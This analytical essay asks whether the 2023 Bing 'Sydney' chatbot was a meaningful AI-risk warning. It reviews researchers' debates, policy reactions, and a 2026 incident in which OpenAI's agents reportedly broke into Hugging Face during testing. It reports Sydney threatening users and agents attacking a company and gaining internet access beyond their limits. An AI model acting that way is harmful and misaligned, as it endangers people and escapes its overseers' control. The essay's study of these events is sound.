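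Sydney looks like a minor cause of the press and policy attention to AI risk. It brought Marcus into policy, and it must have made some people more ready to believe that these systems were hard to control. The letter and the hearing would very probably have happened without it.

### What came of the pause letter

No major laboratory announced a pause in response to the letter. Altman told the Senate that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months, but this was hardly compliance with the letter, since he rejected a pause of fixed length and preferred safety standards that a model would have to meet. One signatory, Peter Reiner of the University of British Columbia, told Struckman and Kupiec that he thought companies had slowed down, but admitted that it was impossible to know.

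The senators were not interested in a pause either. Blumenthal said the rest of the world would not wait, and compared stopping to sticking one's head in the sand. Booker said, "Nobody's pausing," and Marcus agreed.

The letter got a great deal of attention. By 5 May the institute had counted 27,565 signatures, and at the hearing Hawley asked all three witnesses whether they supported a moratorium. The institute said that UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, had used the letter to urge governments to move faster on its ethical principles for AI. In the same week another non-profit, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases. The institute presented this request as part of a wider momentum, which seems fair, though the timing makes it unlikely that the letter caused the request.

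At the hearing, Altman and Marcus supported a new agency that would license powerful models. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred to rely on existing regulators. Congress did not create the agency that year.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI deserved the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it, though none of them had signed the pause letter. The statement was much easier to sign because it contained no request that they stop anything. It also contained no examples, so it can't be used to trace anyone's concern back to Sydney.

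Employees of the leading laboratories took a similarly cautious approach in a 2026 open letter. They asked for the groundwork for controlling the pace of AI development later, without demanding an immediate slowdown. Mowshowitz argued in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this let people sign even if they were not yet convinced that anyone should intervene.

By then, in a much more serious incident, OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Fortune (2026) reported that this appeared to have caused widespread alarm inside and outside the laboratories, which now wanted the government to set rules that applied to everyone. In 2023, Marcus was the only prominent figure to cite Sydney so directly as a reason to demand regulation.

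## Whether Sydney was a meaningful warning

People who argued about whether Sydney was a warning were often answering different questions. Some asked whether the failure resembled the ones that AI safety researchers fear. Others cared more about whether people noticed it, understood it or did anything about it. These questions can have different answers, so it helps to consider them separately.

### Did it resemble the feared failure?

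Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, collected many of the best-known screenshots on the forum LessWrong in mid-February 2023. He called the chatbot misaligned because Microsoft and OpenAI presumably did not want it to threaten customers. ChatGPT also made things up, but users found it very hard to make it threaten them, so Hubinger saw Bing's hostility as a new and worse kind of failure.

Zvi Mowshowitz's roundup *AI #1* (2023) took many of its examples from Hubinger, but also included an objection from the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth argued that a model's words need not describe anything going on inside it, and that Sydney mostly made a dramatic show of being misaligned. The chatbot told von Hagen that its rules mattered more than not harming him, but this did not show that it would hurt anyone to protect the rules, or even that it was aware of them. For Wentworth,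 an output would be misaligned if it really caused harm, or if the model had shaped it to cause harm, such as a message that talked somebody into suicide.

Hubinger replied that he had chosen the examples by what the developers wanted, and by that standard he was right. Wentworth was also right that threats are poor evidence of intentions, which mattered a lot for Sydney because it could only search and write. Intentions matter less once a model controls other software. If a program carries out whatever steps the model writes, a threat written while playing a role can do as much damage as a sincere one.

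*What Bing's chatbot can tell us about AI risk*, published by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, agrees that Bing did things its designers did not want, but argues that a catastrophe would need a system that has goals and plans how to reach them. Such a system would probably also try to protect itself and gain power, because both are useful for almost any goal, an idea known as the instrumental convergence argument. The article doubts that Bing had such goals and considers incomplete training a better explanation for its behavior. On this account, Bing had learned some of what a chatbot needs to learn and did it badly, so that even its worst threats ended with smiley faces.

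The conclusion about Bing is probably correct. The weakest part of the argument is the idea of "having a goal". The author admits in a footnote to being unsure exactly what this means, and therefore whether Bing had one. The author also notes, fairly, that this vagueness is a reason to doubt the whole instrumental convergence argument.

Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk on his blog Cold Takes, answered "yes and no" when he asked whether these were the first signs of the dangers he had described. In Karnofsky's *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, the "no" rests on three premises:

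- Bing was probably acting out a kind of story it had seen before. Its training left little room for it to develop goals of its own.
- It was probably stranger than ChatGPT because, as Gwern had guessed, it had received less RLHF, which might be easy to fix.
- It did not come close to posing a risk of global catastrophe.

The last of these is plainly true. The two about training are guesses, as Karnofsky says, and Microsoft has never published enough to settle them. He also notes that acting out a story could be dangerous in itself.

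Karnofsky's "yes" is about the companies, which were racing to build larger and larger systems with very little idea of what was going on inside them. He guessed that if this continued, they would eventually build something powerful enough to defeat humanity, and might rush it to customers to win market share. Sydney is good evidence that the companies were rushing and didn't understand their systems, but it is hardly evidence that AI will become that powerful, a claim he argues for elsewhere.

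80,000 Hours agreed about the race but was less willing to draw conclusions about dangerous systems. Bing could be cruel, but any harmful information it gave out was easy to find online. 80,000 Hours' best guess was that companies have more reason to be careful as their systems become more dangerous. On this view, Microsoft had shipped buggy software, as the makers of the notoriously broken 2014 video game Assassin's Creed Unity had. That is little evidence of how a company would treat a system that could kill people.

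That argument only works if a company can tell how dangerous its system is. Parakhin wrote on Twitter that the way users provoked the chatbot had been "a genuine surprise", although Microsoft had tested it extensively. 80,000 Hours considered that somebody might build a dangerous system without realising it, but thought this was unlikely to cause a large catastrophe.

So Sydney itself was a poor match for the feared failure, while Microsoft's conduct was a much better one.

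### Was it noticed?

People noticed Sydney. Yudkowsky had argued years earlier that there would be no "fire alarm" for advanced AI, meaning no event that would make it socially acceptable to worry. A LessWrong user disagreed in *Bing chat is the AI fire alarm*. The user claimed to have no status to lose, so volunteered to panic in public, hoping more respectable people would join in.

Some of the user's reasons were good. Bing handled a tricky question much better than ChatGPT, and the user correctly guessed from this that it ran on GPT-4. Microsoft also seemed to have no better way to control it than cutting conversations short. But the user then suggested, while admitting it was speculation, that the childish, emotional character might be a front for a sophisticated manipulator. A commenter replied that shoddy fine-tuning was a more likely explanation.

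The same commenter found Bing scary, but only "in expected ways". They argued that anyone who had followed language models should have expected about this much from GPT-4, and that users could already get GPT-3 to play equally nasty characters. They also doubted that Sydney could help outsiders understand why AI might threaten human survival, and thought it might lead them to the wrong fixes. Another person replied that the alarm had been ringing for years, and that Bing was when "a whole bunch of people finally heard it".

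Both replies can be right, because newcomers can learn a great deal from an event even if experts learn nothing. One commenter, a self-described layman, had vaguely expected dramatic advances in AI around 2050. After ChatGPT, the commenter expected them in the 2020s, and after Sydney, within five years. But this was mostly a lesson about how quickly AI was improving, and someone could learn it without thinking much about whether companies could control their systems.

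In *Why Bing Chat Is the Most Important Failure in AI History*, published in The Algorithmic Bridge, Alberto Romero wrote that he had never seen AI ethicists, safety researchers, scientists and technology journalists agree so broadly. They all thought Microsoft had done a bad job, first by releasing the chatbot before it was ready and then by patching over a hard problem. Romero conceded that their reasons differed, which weakens his claim a good deal. People worried about misinformation and people worried about human extinction can both condemn Microsoft but want entirely different responses.

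Parr (2023), in *Bing, Google, Sydney and the AI Wars*, called Sydney the "best PR that Microsoft has gotten in a long time". Hardly anybody had talked about Bing for years, and now there were thousands of stories about it. Parr thought a chatbot that talked like a person made Microsoft look innovative. He also believed the Bing team had known this could happen and needed the public to find the weak points, which is hard to reconcile with Parakhin's surprise.

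Parr was more convincing about the publicity. Mowshowitz recorded that Microsoft's shares fell from $272 on 14 February to $258 three days later, but were still up 11% for the month, while Google's were up 1%. Bing itself gained little in the longer run. Two years later, in *Early Provocative AI Chatbots, Revisited*, Siegler judged that it was no longer a serious competitor, mainly because better products had appeared. He thought that people pushing the chatbot to its limits had probably sped up the adoption of such tools. If so, Sydney partly helped to promote the technology it was supposed to warn about.

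### Was it understood?

Karnofsky found it disturbing that nobody had a clear explanation of Bing's behavior. Developers find out only after training whether a model is polite or hostile, and then they have to speculate about why. This part of his argument has held up well, since the causes of Sydney's behavior are still uncertain.

*Bing's threats are a warning shot*, another essay from the time, dismisses the question of whether Bing "meant" its threats. It argues that they mattered because the system was powerful and its makers did not know how to control it. That is half right, since Microsoft quickly got enough control to stop the stream of alarming screenshots but did not show that it understood what had caused them.

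IT Brew's *Bing’s off-the-rails ‘Sydney’ chatbot shows limits of language models* was more dismissive. It argued that Sydney had no desires and was producing replies based on text that humans had written, so the warning was for companies, which take a business risk when they add generative AI to a product haphazardly. It also mentioned unsettled questions of privacy and copyright law, and the $100 billion in market value that Google's parent company lost after its own chatbot made a mistake in an advertisement.

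This is sensible advice for a business, but a model's threats are no easier to prevent just because it learned them from human writing. The developers still have to control which parts of that writing the model imitates, and Microsoft had failed to do so.

Mowshowitz thought Sydney might be close to the best case. He had feared that AI systems would appear to do what people asked until they were too powerful to stop. Sydney instead frightened ordinary people while it was still mostly harmless and Microsoft could simply have switched it off. He thought that, with luck, it would teach developers how alien and unpredictable their systems were.

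He also said this could go wrong if developers adopted precautions that kept later, more useful alarms from going off but did not solve the underlying problem. Everyone involved would then believe things were fine, partly because their jobs depended on it. Karnofsky had the same worry. He expected Bing to become less weird over time, because changing an AI's behavior is straightforward, but warned that this might give "false reassurance".

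Gwern's *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* (2024) argues that a weak AI system's attempt at something terrible will usually look incompetent, and perhaps adorable, like a small child who threatens to kill you. We laugh at the child because nearly all children grow into decent adults, but we have no such assurance about AI. Sydney's threat to call the police was funny because Sydney obviously couldn't do it. Microsoft then patched the behavior, and people set Sydney's lines to music and turned them into memes. By August 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen was posting "FREE SYDNEY". Gwern wrote that when similar characters turned up in later models, the natural reaction was boredom.

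Gwern compares this to industrial accidents. Investigators often find many earlier near misses, but because nothing bad had followed right away, people concluded that the danger was exaggerated and carried on.

The comparison with Tay is a persuasive account of how people could come to dismiss such warnings, but Gwern's evidence that they did consists of jokes and a few people's attitudes. Nobody seems to have measured whether people who laughed at Sydney took later failures less seriously. Some of the laughter was justified because Sydney could not carry out most of its threats, but it would be a mistake to assume the same of the next system.

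### Did anyone act on it?

Within days, Microsoft shortened conversations and adjusted the chatbot's tone. The writer Erik Hoel argued in *I am Bing, and I am evil* that Sydney lacked the coherence and intelligence to be a threat but was obviously unsafe, and that Microsoft obviously didn't care. His claim about Microsoft is too harsh, given how quickly the company imposed limits that annoyed its users, though those limits only dealt with this one product.

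Mowshowitz had hoped that companies would lose money whenever they released an AI system without making it safe, which would give them a reason to be more careful. But Microsoft's share price fell only a few percent, in a month when it was well up, so the penalty was small. In politics, Sydney led Gary Marcus to take up policy work but had little other visible effect.

The history of other warnings suggests that this is not unusual. The research group AI Impacts has collected examples of past disasters and their effects. After a tanker ran aground and spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, Congress passed a law phasing in double hulls for tankers. Public concern about climate change rose soon afterwards, but AI Impacts thinks this was mostly unrelated to the spill. Extreme weather may make people more worried about climate change, though the evidence is mixed, and its effect on climate policy is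 even less clear.

These examples suggest that, after a disaster, people are more likely to fix its immediate cause than to deal with a larger danger behind it. Microsoft's limits on chat length fit this pattern.

A warning also has more effect if somebody is ready to respond. The Chernobyl nuclear disaster of 1986 led to two international conventions within five months, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed and had the experts to draft them. AI had no equivalent agency in February 2023.

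At a panel discussion reported in IAPP's *AI risks are here*, a speaker named MacDougall said "it's not always the biggest event that drives new regulation". Timing, public pressure, media reaction and how several shocks combine also play a part. Sydney could have contributed as one of several shocks that spring, even though few of the people involved named it.

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, puts more weight on what people believe beforehand. In *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry*, she describes how seeing a computer talk convinced her that AI would surpass humans in her lifetime, but only because she had already spent years working out what such an event would mean. She thinks several warning shots have already failed because even the experts did not agree on what was happening at the time. The argument between Hubinger and Wentworth is an example, since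 both were alignment researchers looking at the same screenshots and they could not agree on whether these showed misalignment at all.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers called the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents the first real case of the loss of control researchers had long feared. The immediate damage was limited, but Booth pointed out that the same behavior in a hospital or power grid could have done much more harm.

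This matched the feared failure far more closely than Sydney did. Wentworth's objection does not apply, because the agents went beyond writing threats and attacked a real company. The company went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible.

It also had larger consequences. In August OpenAI strengthened the safeguards on its most advanced models, as Maundrill (2026) reported in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Axios reported that the company would rewrite its safety rules. A week later OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) set out its findings and its plans for better security, monitoring and alignment. The company itself called the break-in a warning shot, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World*.

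California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI* (2026). Microsoft faced no comparable lawsuit over Sydney.

OpenAI paused training that autumn for a different reason. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access. The July break-in may have made OpenAI quicker to stop, but that is a guess.

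People may not act on a warning until there is a real victim. But by 2026 AI was also far more capable, and politicians were paying much more attention to it, so a break-in like this might have led to less action in February 2023.

The reaction counts against the strongest version of Gwern's argument, since three years of jokes about Sydney did not stop people from taking this incident seriously. The incident itself also counts against 80,000 Hours' guess that companies will be more careful with more dangerous systems. OpenAI was testing these models rather than selling them to the public, so it may well have been more careful than Microsoft was with Bing, but it still lost control of them.
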